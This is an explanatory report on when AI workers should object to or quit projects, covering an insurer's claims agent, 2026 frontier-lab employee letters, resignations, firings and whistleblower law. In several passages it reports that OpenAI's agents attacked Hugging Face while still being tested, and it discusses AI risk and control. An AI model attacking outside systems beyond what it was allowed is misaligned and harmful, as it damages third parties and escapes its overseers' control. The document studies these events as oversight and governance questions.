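| Keep building and say nothing more | 15,600 |
| Object | 14,040 |
| Leave without objecting again | 13,800 |
| Refuse to work on the launch | 13,500 |
| Object, then leave if that fails | 12,600 |

Leaving beats objecting by only 240 refusals, and objecting becomes the better choice once its chance of working passes about 23%. No engineer can tell a 20% chance from a 25% chance, so she shouldn't use this comparison to decide between leaving and objecting.

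Two other assumptions matter more. The first is the time period, because a delay helps patients once, whereas a lower error rate keeps helping them. Over two years, there would be 28,080 wrong refusals if she objects and 29,400 if she leaves. The second is that the clerks who handle claims during a delay never wrongly refuse one. If they wrongly refuse more than 40 a week, objecting is better than leaving even in the first year. If they wrongly refuse more than 300 a week, any delay hurts patients, and she should want the agent launched soon and then improved.

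The best choice in the table is to object first and leave only if that fails. Once she has left, she can't easily go back and object, because she will have lost access to the data and to the people who decide. If her employer trains a replacement while she is objecting, and her departure then delays the launch by only three weeks, the expected figure is still the lowest, at 13,320. However, the table counts only harm to patients, and she may reasonably give some weight to the financial cost of objecting or leaving.

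### "Someone else would do it"

The replacement argument is sound if the company could quickly hire someone as skilled and as willing, because her leaving would then change little for patients. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said some of his favourite employees had left over its work for US immigration enforcement, and Widder and colleagues note that the contract continued.

An engineer can check the argument that she would simply be replaced by asking how long the last few vacancies took to fill, and whether anyone else could repair her part of the system tomorrow. This argument is more often false on small projects. One contractor who resigned over an ethical concern later heard that the client had cancelled the whole project. He thought a resignation can make a client hesitate, because the consulting firm looks unable to manage the work. The argument also fails if many people leave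 together, since a company that can replace one engineer in a month can't replace forty that quickly.

If a replacement would do exactly the same work, her staying helps patients no more than her leaving would. Being replaceable also gives her no reason to keep quiet, because someone who writes the same code might never notice the refusals, or might notice and say nothing. Her willingness to object therefore makes up more of her value to patients when her code is easy to replace.

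### "I can do more from inside"

Insiders sometimes change decisions, and they know things that outsiders don't. The argument for staying to influence decisions is sound for someone who has access to the decision-makers and has changed their minds before. Leaving would prevent 1,800 wrong refusals in the insurer's first year, so the engineer needs to expect that staying will prevent more.

The best evidence against staying in order to have influence is a record of past attempts. An engineer can list the decisions she changed in the last year and cross out those her managers would have made anyway. If nothing is left, she is relying on influence she doesn't yet have. A promotion may give her some, but one interviewee in the study by Widder and colleagues said that people have to compromise their ideals "quite heavily" to reach a leadership position, so she may no longer want to stop a launch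 once she is senior enough to do it.

She can also check her reason for staying against her calendar. If she says she stays to make the agent safer but has spent only two hours on wrong refusals since March, she is staying for some other reason.

### "A less careful company would lead"

Staff at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, often argue that if their company slows down, a more reckless one will build the most powerful systems instead.

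The argument that a careful company should compete with a less careful rival holds only if three things are true. The rival must be less careful, judged by what it has done. The careful company must be willing to give up some of its lead for safety. And its competing must not make everyone else hurry so much that the benefit disappears. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the careful company would cause a disaster 10% of the time if it led, and the rival 15% of the time. If each has an even chance of leading, the risk is 12.5%, which is lower than the 15% if the rival were certain to lead. But if the rival would take more time without a competitor close behind, and this cut its risk to 11%, the careful company would increase the risk by competing.

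Staff should be especially suspicious of this argument because people at every company can use it. If employees of four companies each believe that theirs is the most careful, at least three groups are wrong. It is also evidence against the argument when a company is clearly ahead and still doesn't slow down.

One way to test the claim that a rival would do the work anyway is to find out what the rival's staff would accept. In February 2026 more than 200 employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic, which had refused to let the US government use its AI for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), the signatories wrote that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in". They argued that this could work only while neither side knew the other's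 position. From the letter, Anthropic's staff could learn that some employees at its rivals supported the same limits, but not whether the rivals' leaders did.

The argument is weak for the insurer. If a competitor launches a worse agent next month, the insurer's own patients are no worse off unless they switch to it.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of the frontier developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI could soon automate AI research and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Each company was under pressure not to slow down alone, so the employees asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that countries would need to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.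 They did not ask any company to slow down yet.

akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of signatories that day, when it had 1,134 entries. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, gave 1,224 the next day. The count passed 1,290 by July 30, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 on August 2.

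The employees who signed the letter were a small share of the companies' staff. Thezvi quotes a calculation, based on employee numbers from LinkedIn, that puts the share at 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. But the signatories were unusually senior, and included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter.

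That makes it a strange kind of objection, because many of the people with the power to slow down were asking for help to do so. For most staff, signing alongside their bosses was probably much safer than objecting to a launch. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, withheld their names. Some may have feared their employers, and others may have wanted to avoid attention from strangers online or protect their chances of a job elsewhere.

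The wording also made the letter easy to sign. Nate Soares of the research institute MIRI complained that it was "softpedaling" a danger that many experts consider a threat to civilization. thezvi agreed that it was softer than the situation deserved but thought a blunter letter would have attracted fewer and less important signatories. Both may be right. People can sign a letter like this for very different reasons, so a signature is little evidence of what the signer would give up.

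### Jacob Coxon leaves, and two colleagues reply

Jacob Coxon, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, all at Anthropic, had signed the letter. On September 8, Coxon resigned and announced he was leaving the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model.

*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the researcher wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic, "Neither company is acting responsibly." He thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that nobody else would act as responsibly. He rejected that argument, telling Mills that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pushing ahead.

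Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected the pressure to race would force companies to cut corners. He thought their safety work was inadequate to that pressure, though Stanciuc notes that he didn't call it fake. He also thought private companies should not be deciding alone to build such systems.

Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him the same night and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his view that Anthropic was "trying its best" but was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem. Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that more senior employees tend to be more worried.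 According to Nolan, he said companies build it anyway because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

Coxon and Hubinger seem to agree about the danger but disagree about whether staying helps. Either could be right, and both could be right about their own jobs, because a researcher who studies how to control AI may well do more good inside than one who makes models more capable. To judge whether Hubinger's reason is sound, an outsider could ask what he has changed at Anthropic and what result would persuade him to leave.

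### Company heads call for a slowdown

Four days after Coxon resigned, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay in which he wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman responded favourably. The next day Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a personal blog.

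The order of events suggests that neither the letter nor the resignation forced the leaders to support a slowdown. Altman had already said in July that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the attack on Hugging Face had rattled him and that, by his account, it had forced OpenAI to pause its training. Amodei had signed the letter on its first day. By September 6, two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had said he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace (quoted in Sloan's *Pacing consensus*, 2026).

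The attack probably worried both staff and leaders, which would explain why they spoke up within weeks of each other. Amodei wrote that he had changed his mind "over the last few months", and gave the speed of AI progress since about the summer as his first concern. He also set out a three-part plan for regulation, which he probably did not work out in the four days after Coxon's announcement. Coxon may have affected when Amodei published it, or how many people read it.

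The letter also can't have caused OpenAI's pause in training, because thezvi had already mentioned Altman's remarks about the pause by the day after the letter appeared. The pause was short. Nolan reports that on August 28 OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

Staff can claim more credit for making private worries public. Before July, an employee who favoured slowing down might have thought that few people at rival companies agreed. Afterwards, anyone could look up hundreds of names, which weakens the argument about rivals a little. Support from Hubinger and Marks probably mattered a great deal in September, because Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and critics could easily have dismissed him if senior colleagues had not said he was right. paddo thinks their support is why his first post had 169 million views within five days,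 compared with about 6 million for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024.

Fortune (2026) counts at least five notable safety-motivated departures or mass statements at frontier developers since 2023. The letter and Coxon's resignation drew attention, but none of the reporting on them identifies a training run or release that a company gave up as a result. OpenAI did shelve GPT-6.1 Astra later in September, but because of its results in internal safety tests. Staff run such tests as part of their ordinary work, so those who stayed and ran them may have changed more than either protest did.

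Coxon also didn't get what he asked for. He had written that the solution might require a temporary ban on making models more capable, but Amodei's essay said that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. paddo concludes that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing", but it was too early to know that on September 13. Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all. If a slowdown suits the company that is ahead, its support is weaker evidence that staff changed anyone's mind.

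### Telling a reason from an excuse

The engineer may sincerely believe she is staying to influence the launch and still be wrong about her motives. One of the best checks is to write down, before the launch, what would make her stop. She might write that she will leave the project if the agent refuses more than 2% of valid claims at launch and still does eight weeks later. She should date the note and give a copy to a friend who doesn't work at the insurer. If those conditions are met and she finds a new reason to stay, the friend can ask why she didn't think of it before.

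One weakness of written limits is that the people bound by them often decide whether they have been reached. OpenAI's safety policy, for example, defines a "critical" level of risk at which the company has pledged to pause development until it has better controls. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that several outside experts thought the Hugging Face attack might have crossed that level. OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had. The engineer's limit is a number, so it is easier to judge, provided that someone other than the launch team measures it.

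A numerical limit can also fail to prevent the harm it was meant to prevent. If the insurer cuts the error rate to 1.9% but sends the agent twice as many claims, the agent will wrongly refuse 380 patients a week, more than before, without reaching her limit. She may also start to treat any rate below 2% as acceptable. The limit itself could be wrong. If she learns that the clerks wrongly refuse 5%, she should change the limit before the agent reaches it and explain the change to the same friend.

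She can test her belief in her own influence by writing down, before each objection, how likely she thinks it is to work. This takes patience, because even if each objection has a 20% chance of working, five in a row will fail about a third of the time. Ten in a row would fail only about 11% of the time, so that many failures should make her doubt the 20% estimate. She should also decide beforehand what counts as success, or she will be tempted to count a polite meeting as one.

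She can check the rival argument in a different way, by imagining an engineer at the company she trusts least giving the same reason for staying there. If she wouldn't accept it from him, she needs to point to something her company has done that his has not. Companies do differ, so she may be able to, but "our people care more" isn't enough, because he would say that too.

Finally, she can ask whether she would take her present job if she were outside the company, knowing what she knows now. If she wouldn't, habit, friends or unvested shares probably keep her there more than her stated reason does. She need not resign immediately, because changing jobs has drawbacks that someone choosing a first job doesn't face. If she stays for the money, she can still object to the launch, and admitting her reason would remove any need to believe that the refusals are harmless.

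## Making objections safe to raise and hard to ignore

The insurer's engineer can object early, politely and with good figures and still be ignored, because nobody at the insurer has to answer her. An organization can change that with six arrangements, listed here roughly in the order it could adopt them: a named person who must answer, a reporting line outside the project, anonymous reporting, authority to stop a release, credit for finding faults, and outside review. Many organizations instead only train staff to speak up, which is cheap and commits leaders to nothing.

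### Training people to speak up

Hospitals have tested this training in trials because junior staff often say nothing when they see a surgeon about to make a mistake. In a randomized trial reported in 2016, Daniel Raemer and colleagues had 71 practicing anesthesiologists attend a workshop on speaking up either before or after a simulated operation in which colleagues made questionable decisions. The workshop made no significant difference to how they challenged their colleagues.

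The surgeon's manner mattered much more in a 2014 trial by Salazar and colleagues. In a simulated operation, a senior surgeon encouraged some medical students to speak up and discouraged others. When the surgeon was about to make a mistake, 23 of the 28 encouraged students (82%) spoke up, compared with 8 of the 27 discouraged students (30%). This was one small trial with students, but it suggests that a manager can silence people very quickly.

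In 2010, Julia Neily and colleagues reported better results from a program that changed routines as well as attitudes. Surgical teams at US veterans' hospitals learned to challenge each other and to hold checklist-guided briefings before and after operations. Deaths after surgery fell by 18% at the 74 hospitals with the program and by 7% at 34 hospitals still waiting for it. The study did not assign hospitals at random, and the checklists may account for most of the improvement. Still, a briefing gives everyone a scheduled moment to object, so nobody has to interrupt. At its launch meeting, the insurer could ask each engineer to name the worst fault she knows of, starting with the most junior.

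Training would probably help an AI team less than a surgical team. In an operating room, the patient is present and the danger is minutes away. An engineer on an AI team has to spend several weeks raising an objection about a percentage with people who would have to delay a launch if they agreed.

### A named person and a date

The cheapest of the six arrangements is a list of concerns, each with a named owner who must reply in writing by a set date. If she misses the date, the concern automatically goes to her boss. The owner also needs a budget, because without one she can only pass the problem on.

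Many people keep quiet because they expect nothing to change, and making objections hard to ignore addresses that reason directly. The evidence is mostly indirect. In the 2023 staff survey of England's National Health Service (NHS), about 62% of respondents felt safe speaking up about anything that concerned them, but only about 50% were confident that their organization would address their concern.

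An owner can meet every deadline by writing "noted", so the insurer could allow only three replies. The owner could promise a fix by a certain date, delay the launch, or accept the risk in a signed statement that gives the number of patients affected. Few managers would want to sign a statement that the agent will wrongly refuse 300 patients a week. If staff raise 40 concerns a month and each takes two hours to answer, the owner has 80 hours of extra work, about half of a full-time job. Her replies will become careless if she has to fit them around her other duties.

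### A reporting line outside the project

The person responsible for handling a concern may also be the person who wants to launch. Staff therefore need a second route to someone whose pay doesn't depend on the project, such as a chief risk officer who can go to the board. The engineer's warning had only a 34% chance of reaching the top through three conversations. Adding a direct route that works 70% of the time raises the chance to about 80%, if the two routes fail independently.

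English hospitals have had a route like this since 2016, after an inquiry into poor care at Stafford Hospital found that managers had not listened to staff. Each NHS trust appoints a Freedom to Speak Up guardian whom staff can approach instead of their managers. Guardians handled more than 30,000 cases in 2023–24, and people reported suffering for speaking up in about 4% of them. Staff do use the guardians, but these figures don't measure how often a hospital then fixed the problem. A guardian can also conceal who made a complaint because it is one among hundreds, which is impossible in a team of eight.

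Leaders can abolish a separate line when it becomes inconvenient or when they reorganize. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that OpenAI has broken up its Preparedness team, having already dissolved its superalignment and AGI readiness teams. Moving safety staff into other teams can put them closer to the work, so this isn't necessarily neglect. But anyone who used to take worries to those teams had to find someone else. A board can make the line harder to abolish by requiring board approval for any change to it.

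### Anonymous reporting

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn pilots at other airlines.

The FAA set up a national reporting program the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could ground them. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received about two million. This history is fairly good evidence that people care who receives their reports, although it can't show how much harm the system prevents.

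Reports to NASA are confidential rather than anonymous. A pilot gives her name, an analyst can call her with questions, and NASA then removes anything that identifies her. If she reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA generally won't fine her or suspend her license, though this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

Reporting problems with AI differs from aviation reporting in two ways. Pilots often report their own mistakes, which the FAA can promise not to punish. The insurer's engineer would be reporting a decision made by her employer, who could punish her for it. She would also be easy to identify. If only three of the eight engineers have seen the error rate, a report that quotes it gives her employer a one-in-three chance of guessing who wrote it. A reporting channel shared by many insurers would make her harder to identify.

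Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied the internal hotline records of more than 1,000 US companies and reported in 2020 that those with more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller settlements. Those companies may also be better run in other ways, but the result is still a good reason not to be reassured by a hotline that receives no reports. Some anonymous reports are too vague to investigate, so the hotline should let the recipient send questions back.

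### Authority to stop a release

Foam struck the space shuttle Columbia's wing during its launch in January 2003. Engineers asked for pictures of the damage, but managers turned them down. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, drafted but never sent an angry email reminding his colleagues that NASA's posters told staff to say so if something wasn't safe. Columbia broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts.

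The managers who had to meet the shuttle's launch date could also waive a technical requirement that threatened it. The investigators recommended an independent technical authority, a group of engineers who would control the requirements and decide on every exception to them. Headquarters would fund the group, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

In 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both declared the shuttle Discovery "no-go", as foam might still break off. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery landed safely, but that hardly proves Griffin was right, since even a launch with a 5% chance of disaster usually goes well. Unlike in 2003, when the engineers' worries stopped several levels below the top, the person who overruled the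 objection knew exactly what it was and took responsibility in public.

Software is easier to stop than a shuttle because a company can release it to only some users. A tester who could limit the insurer's agent to a tenth of claims would probably use that power more readily than the power to cancel the launch. But AI is harder to stop in another way, because it can do harm before release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested, so a power to stop only releases would not have stopped them. At a frontier developer, the power has to cover training and testing too.

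People with authority to stop a release may be afraid to use it because they will often be wrong. Suppose 10 of every 100 launches have a serious fault, and a tester stops 80% of those along with 10% of the sound ones. She will stop 8 faulty launches and 9 sound ones, so more than half of her stops will look like mistakes. Leaders should agree beforehand on how many false alarms they will tolerate. Otherwise, after the second or third false alarm, she will learn that she never really had the authority to stop a release.

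### Credit for faults found

If staff are promoted only for launches, all these arrangements depend on people willing to hurt their own careers. A promotion panel could ask candidates to describe a fault they found and what they did about it, and ask managers to describe a launch they delayed.

Promoting people who raise objections has less direct evidence behind it than the other arrangements. It fits the finding that employees expose more fraud in health care, where they can claim a share of the money recovered, but a promotion is a different kind of reward.

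A quota of faults would penalize an engineer whose system is sound, so it is better to reward engineers for looking. An engineer who carefully reads 200 refusals and finds nothing wrong has done as much work as one who finds 40 errors, and her result is also useful.

### Outside review

An outside reviewer's career doesn't depend on the project's leaders. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) discuss reviews that check whether a frontier developer follows its own safety framework, the document that sets out how it will manage severe risks. They expect such reviews to improve compliance, partly because research in other fields shows that people perform better when they expect an audit. Employees may also tell a reviewer about problems they have not reported to senior management.

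A compliance review checks whether a system follows the framework, not whether the framework is any good. If the insurer's policy allows the agent to wrongly refuse 5% of valid claims, the agent passes when it wrongly refuses 3%.

How much a review accomplishes depends on its design. In the most minimal version that Homewood and colleagues describe, an accounting firm looks at public documents and organization charts, and the company announces that a review took place but doesn't delay any launch to wait for the findings. In the most comprehensive version, the reviewers also interview staff and examine code and monitoring systems every year, and the company publishes a summary and delays certain actions until it complies in key areas. An auditor who hears that a company has had an outside review should ask what the reviewers examined and whether the company had to act on their findings.

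It also matters who picks and pays the reviewer. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in a 2013 study of 473 factories in Gujarat, India, that normally hired their own pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories then cut their pollution. A smokestack reading is much easier to recheck than a judgment about an AI model, so rechecking might not keep AI reviewers as honest.

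Reviewers can also leak what they see. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020, about 12 a year. They recommend logging which files reviewers open, limiting each reviewer's access and keeping the most sensitive documents in a supervised room. Employees may also censor themselves in interviews, especially if a manager is present. The paper relies mainly on analogies with other industries, and one of its contributors works at METR, a nonprofit evaluator that the paper lists as a possible reviewer.

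After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine its records for six days. Their report revealed a lot about the scale of the attack, but critics thought the time and access were too limited.

### What frontier developers promise their staff

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, which VentureBeat reprinted in *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*. They asked AI companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism, support open criticism, and provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a qualified independent organization. They also asked companies not to punish people who go public after other routes have failed.

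OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Six of the 13 signatories had withheld their names, so they evidently did not think a hotline was enough. That summer, a group of senators asked whether OpenAI itself followed the rules against retaliation that it imposes on its suppliers (Senator Schatz's office, *Letter to OpenAI*).

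OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that none of the other six developers it assessed had published theirs in full. In the October 2024 revision of its safety framework, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the framework, protection from retaliation, and a route to the board if the report concerned the executive in charge of the framework.

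No good public survey seems to measure whether staff at these companies trust the channels. The October 2026 survey of AI workers covered meetings rather than hotlines. That survey and the anonymous signatures on "Pacing the Frontier" suggest that many staff are wary, but neither measures trust in a particular company's channel.

### Who the law protects

| Law | Who is covered | Protected disclosures | Position in early December 2026 |
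|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers' staff who handle the risk of critical safety incidents; other staff in some cases | Catastrophic danger or breaches of SB 53, reported inside the company or to government | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Nobody specifically | None of its own | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Employees who report breaches, with an internal channel for safety staff | Good-faith reports that a developer broke the act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
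| EU AI Act | Workers, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Breaches of the act, reported internally, to authorities or sometimes publicly | Protection applies since August 2026 |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees and contractors | AI-related dangers, security lapses and breaches of federal law, reported internally or to government | A bill, apparently not passed |

According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, California's SB 53 protects all employees who report a breach of the law itself. For reports of a catastrophic danger that breaks no law, it protects only "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It is unclear who counts as covered. A researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities probably does, but an engineer who builds the training software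 and notices something alarming may not.

The danger must also be a catastrophic risk, which Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines as one that threatens death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. At $3.1 million a year, the insurer's wrong refusals would take more than 300 years to cost patients $1 billion.

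California's new AI law requires large frontier developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) adds that they must notify staff of their rights in writing every year. According to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, officers and directors receive the reports at least quarterly, but not reports that accuse them of wrongdoing. Employees who win a lawsuit can recover their legal fees. If an employee shows that making a report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway.

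New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, but it doesn't protect whistleblowers. Staff there have to rely on the state's general labor law. That law is broader than SB 53 in that it protects workers in any industry who tell a supervisor or a public body about a practice they reasonably believe is illegal or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

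**Illinois's SB 315** goes further than New York's law, with stronger duties on internal reporting and a requirement for independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). It also amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to forbid retaliation against people who report breaches in good faith (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). Only the state's attorney general can enforce SB 315 itself, with fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations (Freeman Mathis & Gary, *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill*), but employees can sue over retaliation under the Whistleblower Act.

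**The European Union** applies its general whistleblower directive to breaches of the AI Act. Employers with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. People may also go straight to the authorities. They may go public if they have good reason to believe the danger is imminent, or if the authorities take no appropriate action in time. None of the US laws in the table has an equivalent rule. The main limit is that the report must concern a breach of the act, and some of the act's duties do not apply yet.

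**The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act**, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with support from both parties, would protect AI employees and contractors who report a substantial danger, even one that breaks no law. It does not seem to have passed, and it will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

American laws on frontier AI give the insurer's engineer almost no protection, because her employer doesn't train frontier models. General employment law helps her more. In California, it protects employees who report a suspected violation of any law to their employer or the government. Since 2025, the state has also required a qualified clinician, not an AI system, to decide whether care is medically necessary. If the agent refuses claims because it judges the care medically unnecessary, she can report a probable violation of law,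 not just a bad error rate.

### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). Press reports said they had shared the information with an outside AI safety organization.

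Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. He said OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, and gave no details. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes his reply, "Talking to METR was my job." Balesni said OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organizations. Wang, by contrast, said the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, she had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, and she told the executive within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message.

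A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They deny leaking to the press and write that policies for the Hugging Face investigation were "being developed in real time". They say Balesni checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. They ask OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside groups.

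OpenAI responded that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also shared an internal memo agreeing with their recommendations (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). OpenAI has not said publicly what the three did.

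Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI may have had a clear general rule about sensitive information but left unclear how it applied to METR. Each side could then be telling the truth as it sees it. The company may also have good reasons not to publish the details of a personnel investigation.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI says California protects whistleblowers who go to the government or report internally, but not those who go to private groups or the press (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). He thinks disclosures to outside safety organizations probably shouldn't be protected, but notes that this doesn't make the dismissals right.

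The case for confidentiality is strong. Details of how a frontier model works could help a competitor or a hostile government, and a safety nonprofit may be honest but have weak security. The company can't take the information back once it is out. If every employee could decide which outsiders to trust, the company could not promise anyone that its secrets were safe, and it would probably tell its safety staff less. METR's access also depends on OpenAI's confidence that both sides will respect the limits on that access.

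Internal channels all end with the company's own leaders, which is the first argument for protecting employees who take concerns outside the company. If those leaders are the problem, an employee in California can go to the government, but officials may not understand a technical warning or act on it quickly. The people best able to judge the warning often work at organizations like METR. The risk also falls on the public, who never agreed to the company's secrecy rules.

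These arguments conflict less than they seem to. The case for confidentiality is a case against letting employees choose who outside the company hears their concerns, and the case for outside reporting requires only a competent recipient whom the company doesn't control. A government body with technical staff and a legal duty of secrecy would satisfy both. So would an independent reviewer, if the company agreed in advance to let any employee bring it a safety concern and could not withdraw permission when a concern embarrassed the company.

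Clear rules also matter because a dismissal can frighten colleagues even when it is justified. If OpenAI's staff don't know which conversations with METR crossed the line, the careful ones will avoid any that might. OpenAI had already fired two researchers in 2024 for alleged leaking, according to Woo and Palazzolo's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, later said he had shared a planning document with three outside researchers after removing sensitive details. Balesni's letter, two years later, describes something very similar.

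A developer could prevent much of this with one page that lists what staff may share with each outside reviewer and names someone who must answer questions about it within a day. Without such a page, an employee is safest getting written permission first. In California, SB 53 protects a safety researcher who sends evidence of a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, but she can lose her job for sending the same evidence to METR without permission.

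## Measuring whether staff objections work, as AI writes more of the code

Even an organization with good reporting channels needs to find out whether objections change anything. The most useful measure is the share of serious faults that lead to a changed decision. Few organizations could calculate it, because they record only the concerns people raised and so miss the faults nobody mentioned.

### Following 100 faults

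Suppose the insurer's systems had 100 serious faults over two years (the numbers in this example are invented). The table combines deciding to act and speaking up into one step, because an auditor can observe only the speaking up.

| Step | Faults that pass | Share of the previous step | Changed decisions if every fault passed this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the fault | 60 | 60% | 5 |
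| Someone who noticed feels responsible | 36 | 60% | 5 |
| Someone raises it | 18 | 50% | 6 |
| It reaches a person who can stop the release, who takes it seriously | 6 | 33% | 9 |
| The decision changes | 3 | 50% | 6 |

A campaign that persuaded staff to raise every fault they felt responsible for, rather than 50% of them, would still change only 6 decisions out of 100. Getting every raised fault to someone who can stop the release would change 9.

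Improving any step by a tenth has the same effect on the total, so the narrowest step matters most only because it has the most room to improve. It matters even more than the table shows if the executives have time to consider only six warnings, because doubling the number of warnings would then change nothing.

The total number of faults, 100 in this example, is the hardest figure to find because nobody has a complete list. One way to estimate it is to have outsiders search the same systems without seeing the staff's list. Suppose they find 50 serious faults, and staff had already noticed 30 of those. Staff then seem to notice about 60% of faults, so if they noticed 60 in all, there were probably about 100. Some faults are hard for anyone to see, which makes the true total higher and the share that staff noticed smaller.

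The auditor can then trace each fault through emails, tickets and meeting notes to see how far it got. Dated records are better than interviews here, because after a failure many people sincerely remember having had doubts.

If 3 faults in 100 led to a changed decision, the long-run share could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 9%, so a rise to 6 the next year might be luck. An organization will probably learn which step loses the largest share of faults well before it can prove that the overall share leading to changed decisions has risen.

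### Why eight witnesses may be no better than two

If *n* people know about a fault and each has a chance *p* of reporting it, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance rises quickly with *n*, unless *p* falls because people rely on each other to speak, as in the earlier example of the eight engineers.

In 1985 the sociologist Andreas Diekmann used a model he called the volunteer's dilemma to show how far the chance of a report might fall when several people know about a fault. Suppose every engineer wants the fault reported, and the benefit to her is twice the burden of reporting it herself. If she is the only one who knows, she will report it. If others know, reporting is worthwhile to her only if there is at least a 50% chance that all of them will stay silent. When all the engineers reason this way without talking to each other, the chance that each one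 reports settles where she is indifferent between reporting and waiting.

| People who know | Each one's chance of reporting | Chance that somebody reports | Chance if each one's stayed at 50% |
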